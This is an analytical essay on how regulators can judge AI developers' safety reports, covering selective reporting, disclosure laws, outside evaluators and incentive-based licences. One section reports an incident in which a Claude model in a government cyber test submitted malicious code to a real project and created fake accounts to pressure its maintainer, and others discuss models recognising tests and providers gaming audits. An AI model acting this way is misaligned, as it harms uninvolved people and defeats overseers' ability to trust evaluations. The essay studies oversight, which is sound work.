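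The effect of 27 hidden versions depends on how similar they are. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related versions can require the same extra margin as between 5 and 19 independent ones. Since outsiders know neither the number of versions nor their similarity, Yang and Chen ask how many hidden attempts it would take to undermine a published lead under various assumptions. A regulator could ask the same about a reported likelihood ratio of 20. In the bell-curve example, that ratio still favours "acceptable" if the developer ran nine independent evaluations, but not if it ran ten.

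Yang and Chen examined 394 leads between neighbouring models on a different leaderboard. Even assuming no selective reporting, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing. Selective reporting was a problem mainly for the other three, one of which lost its statistical support if the company had tested as few as three versions.

This evidence concerns how capable or likeable a model is, and doesn't show a developer hiding a failed safety test. A count like Turner's for safety evaluations would need a full list of the evaluations each developer ran, including abandoned ones, and no such public list appears to exist. The closest evidence is that Kaur found counts and totals missing from developers' disclosures, but those omissions may be due to carelessness.

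A developer wants a high score on a leaderboard but a low score on a safety test of whether its model can help build a weapon. It could get that low score by prompting the model in several ways and reporting only the result that showed the least capability.

### When silence is evidence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that selective reporting can be self-defeating. In their models, a seller knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost. The seller may keep quiet but can't lie, and buyers know all this.

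The evaluation with a top ratio of 20 shows how the argument works. Its other possible ratios were 1, for 16% of models of either kind, and 0.05, for 4% of acceptable models and 80% of unacceptable ones. Suppose developers publish a 20 and hide anything lower. They would then stay silent after 20% of evaluations of acceptable models and 96% of evaluations of unacceptable ones, so a regulator should give silence a ratio of about 0.21. But a developer with a 1 would do better to publish it than to be assigned 0.21. Once those developers publish too, only those with a 0.05 stay silent, so the regulator can treat silence as a 0.05 and they gain nothing by hiding the result.

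Antidepressant makers evidently did gain something, or at least lost little, from leaving bad trials unpublished. Ronald Dye's 1985 paper *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* offers an explanation, which is that the audience may not know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose half of all developers never ran the evaluation, whether or not their models are acceptable. Developers with a 20 or a 1 still publish. Silence now comes from everyone who didn't run it and from those who got a 0.05:

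Ratio for silence = (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.52 / 0.90 ≈ 0.58

A developer whose result has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 can stay silent and look the same as developers with no result to report. A regulator that started with even odds would then give the developer's model a 37% chance of being acceptable, compared with 5% if it had seen the result. If nine in ten developers had not run the evaluation, the likelihood ratio for silence would be 0.92, and the regulator would learn almost nothing from it.

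This is why advance notice of trials is valuable. The FDA knows that a trial took place, so the company can't pretend there is nothing to report. Doctors had no list of trials for the older drugs, so they couldn't tell an unpublished trial from one that nobody had run. An AI regulator could get some of this benefit by asking each developer whether it ran a particular evaluation and punishing false answers.

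A developer may have innocent reasons for not reporting a test, even when everyone knows that it took place. It may withhold the details of a biological test because they would help someone build a weapon, or drop an evaluation because its software was broken. A regulator that treated every unreported result as a failure would be unfair to such developers. But they could still show the regulator the results in confidence or, before seeing the model's results, record why they were dropping a test.

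### Laboratories select too, and developers publish bad news

Selective reporting can also happen in forensic work, even though the laboratory is supposed to be neutral. Police decide which exhibits to send for testing, and analysts decide how to process them. An analyst who tried every peak threshold on the plastic bag in the Californian drug case and reported only the ratio they liked best would be doing what the developer with ten evaluations did.

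Lawyers also choose which results to present. In England and Wales, the defence can generally keep an expert's report private if it is unhelpful, so a jury that hears from one defence expert may not know that others were consulted. The prosecution must disclose material that might help the defence, which limits how selective it can be if it follows the rule. The defence can also often have the same exhibit retested, whereas outsiders can repeat a developer's tests only if they have enough access to the model.

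Developers also publish bad news. OpenAI published its "Critical" cybersecurity rating for Astra, and Anthropic published its higher estimate of catastrophic risk. A company that disclosed only its most flattering results would have withheld such findings, so a regulator has some reason to trust these two developers more than the best-of-ten formula alone would suggest.

A regulator shouldn't conclude from a long list of modest failings in a system card that the developer has disclosed everything. In the example based on Dye's argument, developers publish a likelihood ratio of 1, because silence would look worse, and hide only a ratio of 0.05. The list could therefore still omit one very bad result.

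## What AI regulators and outside evaluators are shown

Whether a regulator notices that omission depends on what the developer has to hand over. Under laws in Europe and the United States, officials mostly get the developer's conclusions and test summaries. Outside evaluators have sometimes seen much more, usually because a developer chose to show them.

### What officials receive

In the EU, developers can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Before releasing one of the most advanced models, a company that has signed the code sends the AI Office a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks.

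Five examples show what a test was like but reveal little about rare failures. If a model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts, five randomly chosen answers will all be harmless 77% of the time. The code also calls for any particular example that materially affects the assessment, but a developer can provide only the examples it has noticed.

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test a model, unless they can't find any or the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. Under the AI Act itself, the Commission can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including the source code. Its powers to enforce the rules for these models began in August 2026. If the AI Office used these powers to run its own tests, it would not need the developer's likelihood ratio.

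The American state laws give officials less. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and controlling catastrophic risks. The transparency report summarises a large developer's risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role. Developers also send officials assessments of catastrophic risks and reports of critical safety incidents, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

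The original version of New York's RAISE Act would have let the state's attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. Under the final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, developers report instead to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), that office can make rules, so it might later ask developers for more.

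Illinois SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires independent audits of large developers. They will need one every year from January 1, 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

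| Law | What officials get | Raw test results | List of every test run | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code and AI Act | Model report with the developer's reasons | At least five examples from each relevant evaluation | Relevant evaluations only | Commission can demand it |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of assessments and results; incident reports | Not required | Not required | Not required |
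| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Summaries of assessments and results; incident reports | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Summaries, incident reports and a redacted audit report | Not required | Not required | Not required |

A regulator that sees only a summary can't recalculate the developer's likelihood ratio under other assumptions, though it could with the harm rates in the earlier examples. It can still ask how likely this developer would be to produce such a summary if the risk were unacceptable. Comparing several years of summaries with what later happened with each model would help it answer. But officials will learn about later problems mainly from incident reports, which cover only severe events.

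### What the Illinois auditor checks

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. A developer can faithfully follow a poor framework, so a clean audit does not mean the model's risk is acceptable.

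The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state Senate passed, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of whatever the developer published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its own premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

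The state will see less than the auditor. Greenberg Traurig confirms that, under the enacted law, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and send both to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. In the Senate's version, officials who request the report also get a redacted copy. That version exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from public-records requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one, but the audit provisions give officials no right to it.

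Even an auditor who never tests the model can make a reported likelihood ratio more useful, by providing evidence about the developer's honesty. Suppose four in five developers report honestly, and would report a 20 for 60% of acceptable models and 3% of unacceptable ones. The fifth would report a 20 whatever its tests found. A regulator that can't tell them apart should treat a 20 as:

(0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.03 + 0.2) = 0.68 / 0.224 ≈ 3

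Suppose that honest developers always pass an audit and that the audit catches nine in ten dishonest ones. The 0.2 in each bracket then falls to 0.02, and a 20 from a developer with a clean audit has a likelihood ratio of 0.50 / 0.044, or about 11. If the audit caught only half of the dishonest developers, the ratio would be 4.7. These figures are invented, but they show that an audit's value depends heavily on how often it catches misreporting, which nobody will know for the first few years.

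The Senate's version requires summaries only of assessments that the developer carried out under its own framework, so a company could leave out an embarrassing test that the framework never mentioned. An auditor with access to internal records might find that test. But the audit report doesn't have to list every test the developer ran, and the auditor could list the omission as a deviation only if they considered it a breach of the law.

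### The Mythos 5 incident, examined twice

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body, tested how well Claude Mythos 5 could attack computer systems by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice at the time, and that the test ran without Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

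AISI and Anthropic each published an investigation on October 23. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two had agreed to let a few researchers on each side read the transcripts unredacted, while a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI could also read the full written reasoning of every model it tested, but it lacked information about how the developers had trained the models. Its suspicion that training had favoured finishing the task over staying within limits therefore rests on indirect evidence.

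Anthropic examined the worst transcript in depth and then the other eight. AISI focused on the worst one and replayed it from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, with a program simulating the internet. Researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run AISI observed, even with 16 edits. When researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

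A safety evaluation limited to asking Mythos 5 about such an attack would therefore have given a reassuring result. Even if a developer calculated a correct likelihood ratio for the model's answers, a regulator would learn very little from it about what the model does during a long task.

AISI then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and each of the other six models in 8% or fewer. Among Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 never did. These newer models also identified the scenarios as alignment tests much more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether they were better aligned or better at spotting tests. If both explanations predict a rate near zero, observing a low rate gives a likelihood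 ratio of about 1 between them.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement. Anthropic may have good reasons for its view because it knows how it trained the newer models, but it also has a financial interest in them because it sells them.

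Anthropic and AISI largely agree about the model's conduct. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI concluded that the model had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because every clearly invalid argument it gave about the maintainer supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Anthropic had found a similar bias in Mythos 5's reasoning while investigating a separate incident.

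A regulator shouldn't count this agreement as two independent findings, since both teams read the same transcripts and discussed their results together. AISI's 100 scenarios do add new evidence. Each organisation also published information that reflected badly on itself, which is further evidence, since Anthropic had built the model and AISI had connected it to the internet. METR is also receiving the transcripts and will review the incident separately.

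AISI could investigate all this because it had run the test and held all 43 transcripts. Someone given five transcripts at random, the minimum number of examples the EU code requires, would have had an 88% chance of missing the worst run and a 29% chance of seeing none of the nine.

Officials in Illinois might not have heard about a model that deceived a stranger, without causing harm, in a test run by someone other than its developer. In the Senate's version of the law, a critical safety incident involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its own developer to escape control. This deception appears to fall outside that definition.

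Developers can also miss evidence in their own files. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company discovered these transcripts in August because it was assembling the underlying records for METR, an outside evaluator. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity. A regulator that had received only the July disclosure would have had an honest report that omitted one incident.

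### What METR saw

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much an outside evaluator's access can vary. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report and other materials. METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places. It accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion, despite the doubts described earlier about how sensitive the alignment assessment was.

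In another review, METR assessed a section on the risks of models automating AI research. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* tries to mark each conclusion that depends on nonpublic evidence. This helps a regulator see which conclusions it could check itself and which it must take on trust.

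METR saw much less in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording and improved a method after Anthropic's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

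Redactions leave a regulator unsure what the missing passages contain. For its Claude Mythos Preview risk update, Anthropic let some external reviewers see the redacted text and asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR similarly assessed redactions in its pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. A regulator that trusts METR can use the public version with more confidence.

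The developer's right of veto may harm the regulator less than it seems to. Suppose a reviewer would endorse the developer's conclusion for 90% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 3, even if the developer would have vetoed a critical review. The veto matters when no review appears. A regulator that knew a review had taken place could treat the silence as a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or 1/7, but a regulator that didn't know would learn little.

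A developer could also commission several reviews and publish only a favorable one. If it hired three independent reviewers, at least one would endorse its conclusion for nearly all acceptable models and 66% of unacceptable ones, so a published endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5. There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this, but a regulator should ask any developer how many reviews it commissioned.

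Evaluators also learn from talking to a developer's staff, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely staff may talk. OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust", and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute that account and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak described being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

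Outsiders can't tell which account is right. But if employees elsewhere become unsure what they may tell an evaluator, the evaluator will hear less, and a review that finds no problems will be weaker evidence that there are none. The Illinois law may not reassure those employees. The Senate's version protects safety staff who report a serious danger to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients.

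### Reasons for showing less

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. A detailed account of how a company monitors its models could help an intruder or a model evade that monitoring. The Senate's version of the Illinois law allows redactions that protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These reasons for secrecy are stronger against publication than against showing a regulator in confidence, although each additional copy increases the risk of theft.

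Regulators may also lack the staff to use what they receive. A first automated search of its 481 million transcripts left Anthropic with 9.2 million to examine. Someone who read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. A regulator could do the same, but would need to know how often Claude overlooks misconduct by other Claude models. Money is a smaller obstacle in Illinois, where the Senate's version makes large developers pay the state's costs of administering the law.

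An evaluator that can't compel access has to stay on reasonable terms with developers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. AISI had tested the model by October, after its release. An evaluator worried about future access might soften its reviews. If the reviewer in the earlier example endorsed the developer's conclusion for 60% of unacceptable models instead of 30%, the likelihood ratio for an endorsement would fall from 3 to 1.5.

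Penalties for false statements could make a developer's own reports more reliable. The Senate's version of the Illinois law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that presented its best result out of ten as if it were the only one might well be making a misleading statement. But the penalty applies to companies with revenues above $500 million, so the fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, and a company facing a costly delay might accept that risk.

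The same provision exempts a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. This rightly protects honest mistakes, but a developer could also report an overconfident ratio of 20 without penalty if its modelling assumptions were defensible. Liability could also discourage developers from giving numbers at all, because "very unlikely" is harder to prove false than a ratio of 20, so a regulator that wants numbers may have to require them.

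### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Placing evaluators inside the developer's offices, as METR and Anthropic tried for three weeks in March 2026, can avoid some of these problems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require this of the leading laboratories. The law would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Anthropic has already announced wider access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect this access to apply to METR's future work.

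A resident evaluator could see which tests a developer planned, abandoned or repeated. In the earlier bell-curve example, the evaluator could tell the regulator whether a reported likelihood ratio of 20 was a single result, in which case the ratio is 20, or the best of ten, in which case it is only 0.76. The evaluator could report this in one sentence without revealing trade secrets.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The phrase usually means companies have bent regulation to serve their own interests. Sacks was attacking the whole plan, not just resident evaluators, but the charge is worth taking seriously because Amodei runs one of the companies that would host them. Rules that a large laboratory can easily afford might heavily burden a smaller rival.

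Residents could also be captured by coming to share the outlook of the people they work beside. Rotating them between companies would help, but they would then carry secrets from one competitor to the next. Residents would also need enough expertise to notice when something was missing, and people with that expertise often work for developers or hope to. A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's October report *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Without a licence requirement, it would be easier to find enough evaluators but harder for a regulator to know how far to trust each one.

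Most of the benefit to the regulator depends on whom the resident reports to. METR's October review reached the public because Anthropic chose not to veto it. A law could give residents the right to tell the regulator, without the developer's approval, about any test they had seen, and still let the developer remove sensitive details from anything the residents publish.

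## A proposed licence based on the developer's own prediction

Resident evaluators would help a regulator find out what a developer knows. Another approach lets the developer keep that knowledge private but makes it stake money on it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer pay a fee, predict how its model will behave, and receive a licence to earn up to a certain amount. (This is not the Singh who studied the AI leaderboard.) A likelihood ratio on audit data determines the amount, with the developer's prediction in the numerator and the behaviour that the regulator prohibits in the denominator. Like the hybrid equation, the scheme combines two parties' numbers, but Lund and Iyer's objection doesn't apply to it.

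### Making a bad product a losing bet

The idea comes from work on drug regulation. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that doesn't. A trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of useless ones. Whether 5% is strict enough depends on how much approval is worth to the company. If approval brings $100 million, a company with a useless drug can expect 5% of that, so it loses $5 million on average by running the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

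Bates and colleagues made the same calculation for simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million in total. If a drug must succeed in two trials, testing a placebo loses money on average, even when approval would bring $10 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, as in a loose version of the FDA's accelerated pathway, testing the same placebo makes $444 million on average. The calculation omits lawsuits, damaged reputations and insurers' reluctance to pay for doubtful drugs, so real companies have less reason to try this.

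Their remedy is to make the permitted profit depend on the evidence. Before the trial, the company chooses a rule that turns each possible result into a cap on its profits. The regulator accepts any rule under which a useless drug would earn, on average, no more than the trial cost. A company that knows its drug is useless then can't expect to profit from a trial. Dividing the cap by the trial cost gives what statisticians call an e-value, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 for a useless drug. A likelihood ratio is an e-value because its average is exactly 1 when the second proposition is true.

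### A developer declares 0.5%

Suppose an AI regulator prohibits harm rates of 2% or more in a certain kind of interaction, and a developer declares a rate of 0.5%. The developer pays a $10 million fee, and its licence starts at the same amount. An auditor then examines interactions one by one. A harmless interaction has a probability of 0.995 at the declared rate and 0.98 at the prohibited rate, so it multiplies the licence by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.015. A harmful one multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. After 300 harmless interactions, the licence has grown about 95-fold, to $953 million.

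Now suppose the developer is lying and the true rate is 2%. The average factor for each interaction is:

0.98 × (0.995 / 0.98) + 0.02 × (0.005 / 0.02) = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1

The true probabilities cancel, leaving the declared ones, which add up to 1 whatever rate the developer declares. If the interactions are independent, the average factor over all 300 is also 1, so the developer gets back its $10 million on average and makes no profit from the lie. With a true rate of 3%, it would get back only about $1 million on average. A developer whose rate really is 0.5% would get back $307 million on average.

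| Harmful interactions out of 300 | Licence | Chance if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $953 million | 22.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 | $235 million | 33.5% | 1.4% |
| 2 | $58 million | 25.2% | 4.4% |
| 3 | $14 million | 12.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 or more | $3.5 million or less | 6.5% | 85.1% |

Singh and colleagues also cap the licence. A cap of $500 million would reduce the lying developer's average to $8.9 million, so the developer would lose money. They prove that a compliant developer can still expect a profit if the cap is at least about 2.7 times the fee.

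The declared rate need not be what the developer expects. With no upper limit on the licence, a developer with a true rate of 0.5% would do better on average by declaring zero. Its licence would reach $4.3 billion after 300 harmless interactions and fall to nothing after a single harmful one, for an average of $953 million instead of $307 million. Bates and colleagues prove that a company maximising its average profit, up to some limit, will choose an all-or-nothing licence like this. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat the declared rate as evidence about the model.

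### Terms of a bet

Lund and Iyer object to the hybrid equation because it presents a mixture of two people's numbers as one person's rational belief. That objection doesn't apply to the $953 million, which is a payoff rather than a belief. Two people can agree on the terms of a bet while disagreeing about who will win, so the regulator doesn't have to believe the 0.5%, and the developer doesn't have to think 2% is the right limit. Setting the payoff also requires no prior odds, because the average factor for a model with a 2% harm rate is 1 however common such models are.

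A regulator that then multiplied its prior odds by 95 would face the old problem again, because the 95 depends on the developer's choice of 0.5%.

The scheme also limits only what a developer earns on average from a bad model, so it protects the public only if developers with bad models stay away. They will stay away only if they know their models are bad, and Bates and colleagues admit that drug companies seldom know this about their drugs. Suppose overconfident developers enter 20 models with a true rate of 2% for every one with a rate of 0.5%. From the table, developers would earn back at least the fee on about 15% of the bad models and 93% of the good ones. About three-quarters of the models that earned back the fee would be bad. To estimate that share in practice, the regulator would need prior odds.

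### Rules that a mixture can defeat

The main theorem in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* identifies the rules that such a scheme can enforce perfectly, keeping out every non-compliant developer and attracting every compliant one. Apart from a technical condition about borderline cases, the only requirement is that any random mixture of prohibited behaviours is also prohibited. A rule prohibiting harm rates of 2% or more meets this requirement, because mixing models with such rates always gives a rate of 2% or more.

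A checklist can fail if, for example, it requires a model to have a harm rate below 2% in each of biology and cybersecurity. Model A has a rate of 3% in biology and 0% in cybersecurity, and model B has the reverse, so both are prohibited. A developer that sends each request to A or B at random has a rate of 1.5% in both fields and complies. But the average value of any licence for this mixture is midway between its values for A and for B. If the licence wouldn't earn back its fee for either model, it won't for the mixture, even though the mixture complies.

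The regulator then has to shut out some developers that comply or let in some that don't. It could avoid this by limiting a weighted average of the two rates, but a model's good record in cybersecurity could then offset a bad one in biology. This matters for AI because developers' own safety frameworks set separate thresholds for different dangers.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with three prohibited behaviours. Each behaviour gave two outcomes a probability of 35% and the third, a different one each time, 30%. A developer that chose among the behaviours at random produced each outcome a third of the time, which matched none of the three behaviours. A regulator that tested against each behaviour separately granted the developer a licence, but when the regulator also prohibited mixtures, the developer had no reason to enter.

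They also tried the scheme on software that sorts photographs into land birds and water birds. In the training photographs, 95% of the water birds were on water, so a model could do well by relying on the background. The regulator prohibited the behaviour of a model that had learned this shortcut. The fee was 15 and the upper limit was 250. A model trained to resist the shortcut reached the limit, while the prohibited one never earned back its fee. The difference came from hard cases, such as water birds on land.

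A third experiment simulated a fairness rule under which two groups' rates of favourable decisions had to differ by less than 0.6. Some developers with a true gap of 0.5 complied with the rule but stayed out, because the test's measure overstated the gap. Developers began to take part at a gap of 0.45. No company staked real money in any of these experiments, so they are a better test of the arithmetic than of how companies would respond to the incentives.

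### Stopping on a lucky streak

*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows that stopping the audit after a lucky run doesn't help a developer with a prohibited model. However the developer chooses when to stop, its average licence can't exceed the fee. The chance that the licence ever reaches 95 times the fee is at most 1 in 95.

If a developer sells its model during the audit, its licence may later shrink below what it has already earned. To avoid this, Chugg and colleagues suggest fixed payments at milestones. The regulator divides each payment by the factor that triggers it, and the results must add up to no more than the fee. With a $10 million fee, it could allow $50 million of earnings when the factor first reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 100, since 50/10 + 500/100 = 10. The developer must also pay the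 fee for every audit it starts, because otherwise it could run several and submit only the best.

### When the audit data are wrong

All these results assume that the audited interactions are a fair sample of what the model does. A developer that made three of four harmful answers look harmless would raise its licence from $3.5 million to $235 million. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, point out that companies usually know when a regulator is auditing them. They calculate that changing two answers in a fairness audit of 400 cases can hide a difference of one percentage point between two groups.

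Something similar may have happened with Meta's public library of advertisements. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta realised that Japanese regulators were searching the library to judge how well it dealt with scams. Staff identified the most popular search terms, ran them repeatedly and deleted advertisements that looked fraudulent. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Japan did not impose the advertiser checks it had been considering. Meta said the removals were part of genuine enforcement. They did get rid of some scams, but they also made the advertisements regulators sampled look better than the rest.

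Godinot and colleagues propose that the company answer a much larger set of questions, with encryption hiding which ones the auditor will count. The company would then have to falsify many more answers, and the auditor would be more likely to catch it. This doesn't help if the model detects that the whole set is a test. A model with a harm rate of 3% in ordinary use and 0.5% in the audit would earn its developer an average licence of $307 million, even if nobody had tampered with anything.

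Auditing ordinary use would be better. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) designs a related scheme to stop a provider from secretly switching to a cheaper model. Customers' payments depend on a likelihood ratio based on the quality of the work they receive. In the paper's data, Claude Opus 4.1 completed 61% of tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, but Opus cost more than three times as much to run, which gives a provider a financial reason to switch. Customers have good reason to report poor work, but a customer who wanted help with a weapon would not report getting it, so a regulator would need access to the conversations.

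The model may also change after the audit. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) examined AI providers' contracts and found none that guaranteed a particular model would stay the same or that the provider would announce changes. It also notes that OpenAI changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can alter the same model's output. A licence would therefore have to cover one fixed version, or the audit would have to continue for as long as the model was on sale.

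### Harms too rare or too large

If the regulator prohibits a harm rate of one in a million and the developer declares one in four million, 300 harmless interactions increase a $10 million licence by only about $2,250. Multiplying the licence by 95 would take about six million. A developer with an excellent model would have little reason to pay the fee unless the audit was very large.

Very large harms are a problem for the licence because the developer can lose no more than its fee, while the public can lose far more. Even a developer with four harmful interactions in the table may earn $3.5 million, and a single customer could cause a catastrophe. The developer may also gain from a release in ways the licence doesn't count, such as attracting investors or getting ahead of a rival. If those gains are worth $50 million, a $10 million fee won't keep a bad model off the market. The regulator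 could raise the fee, but Singh and colleagues warn that high entry costs favour large, established companies.

They also mention a version that uses penalties instead of licences, in which a developer with bad results would pay more. But no company can pay for damage that exceeds everything it owns. If a model might help someone start a pandemic, the regulator needs the power to keep it off the market whatever the developer is willing to bet.
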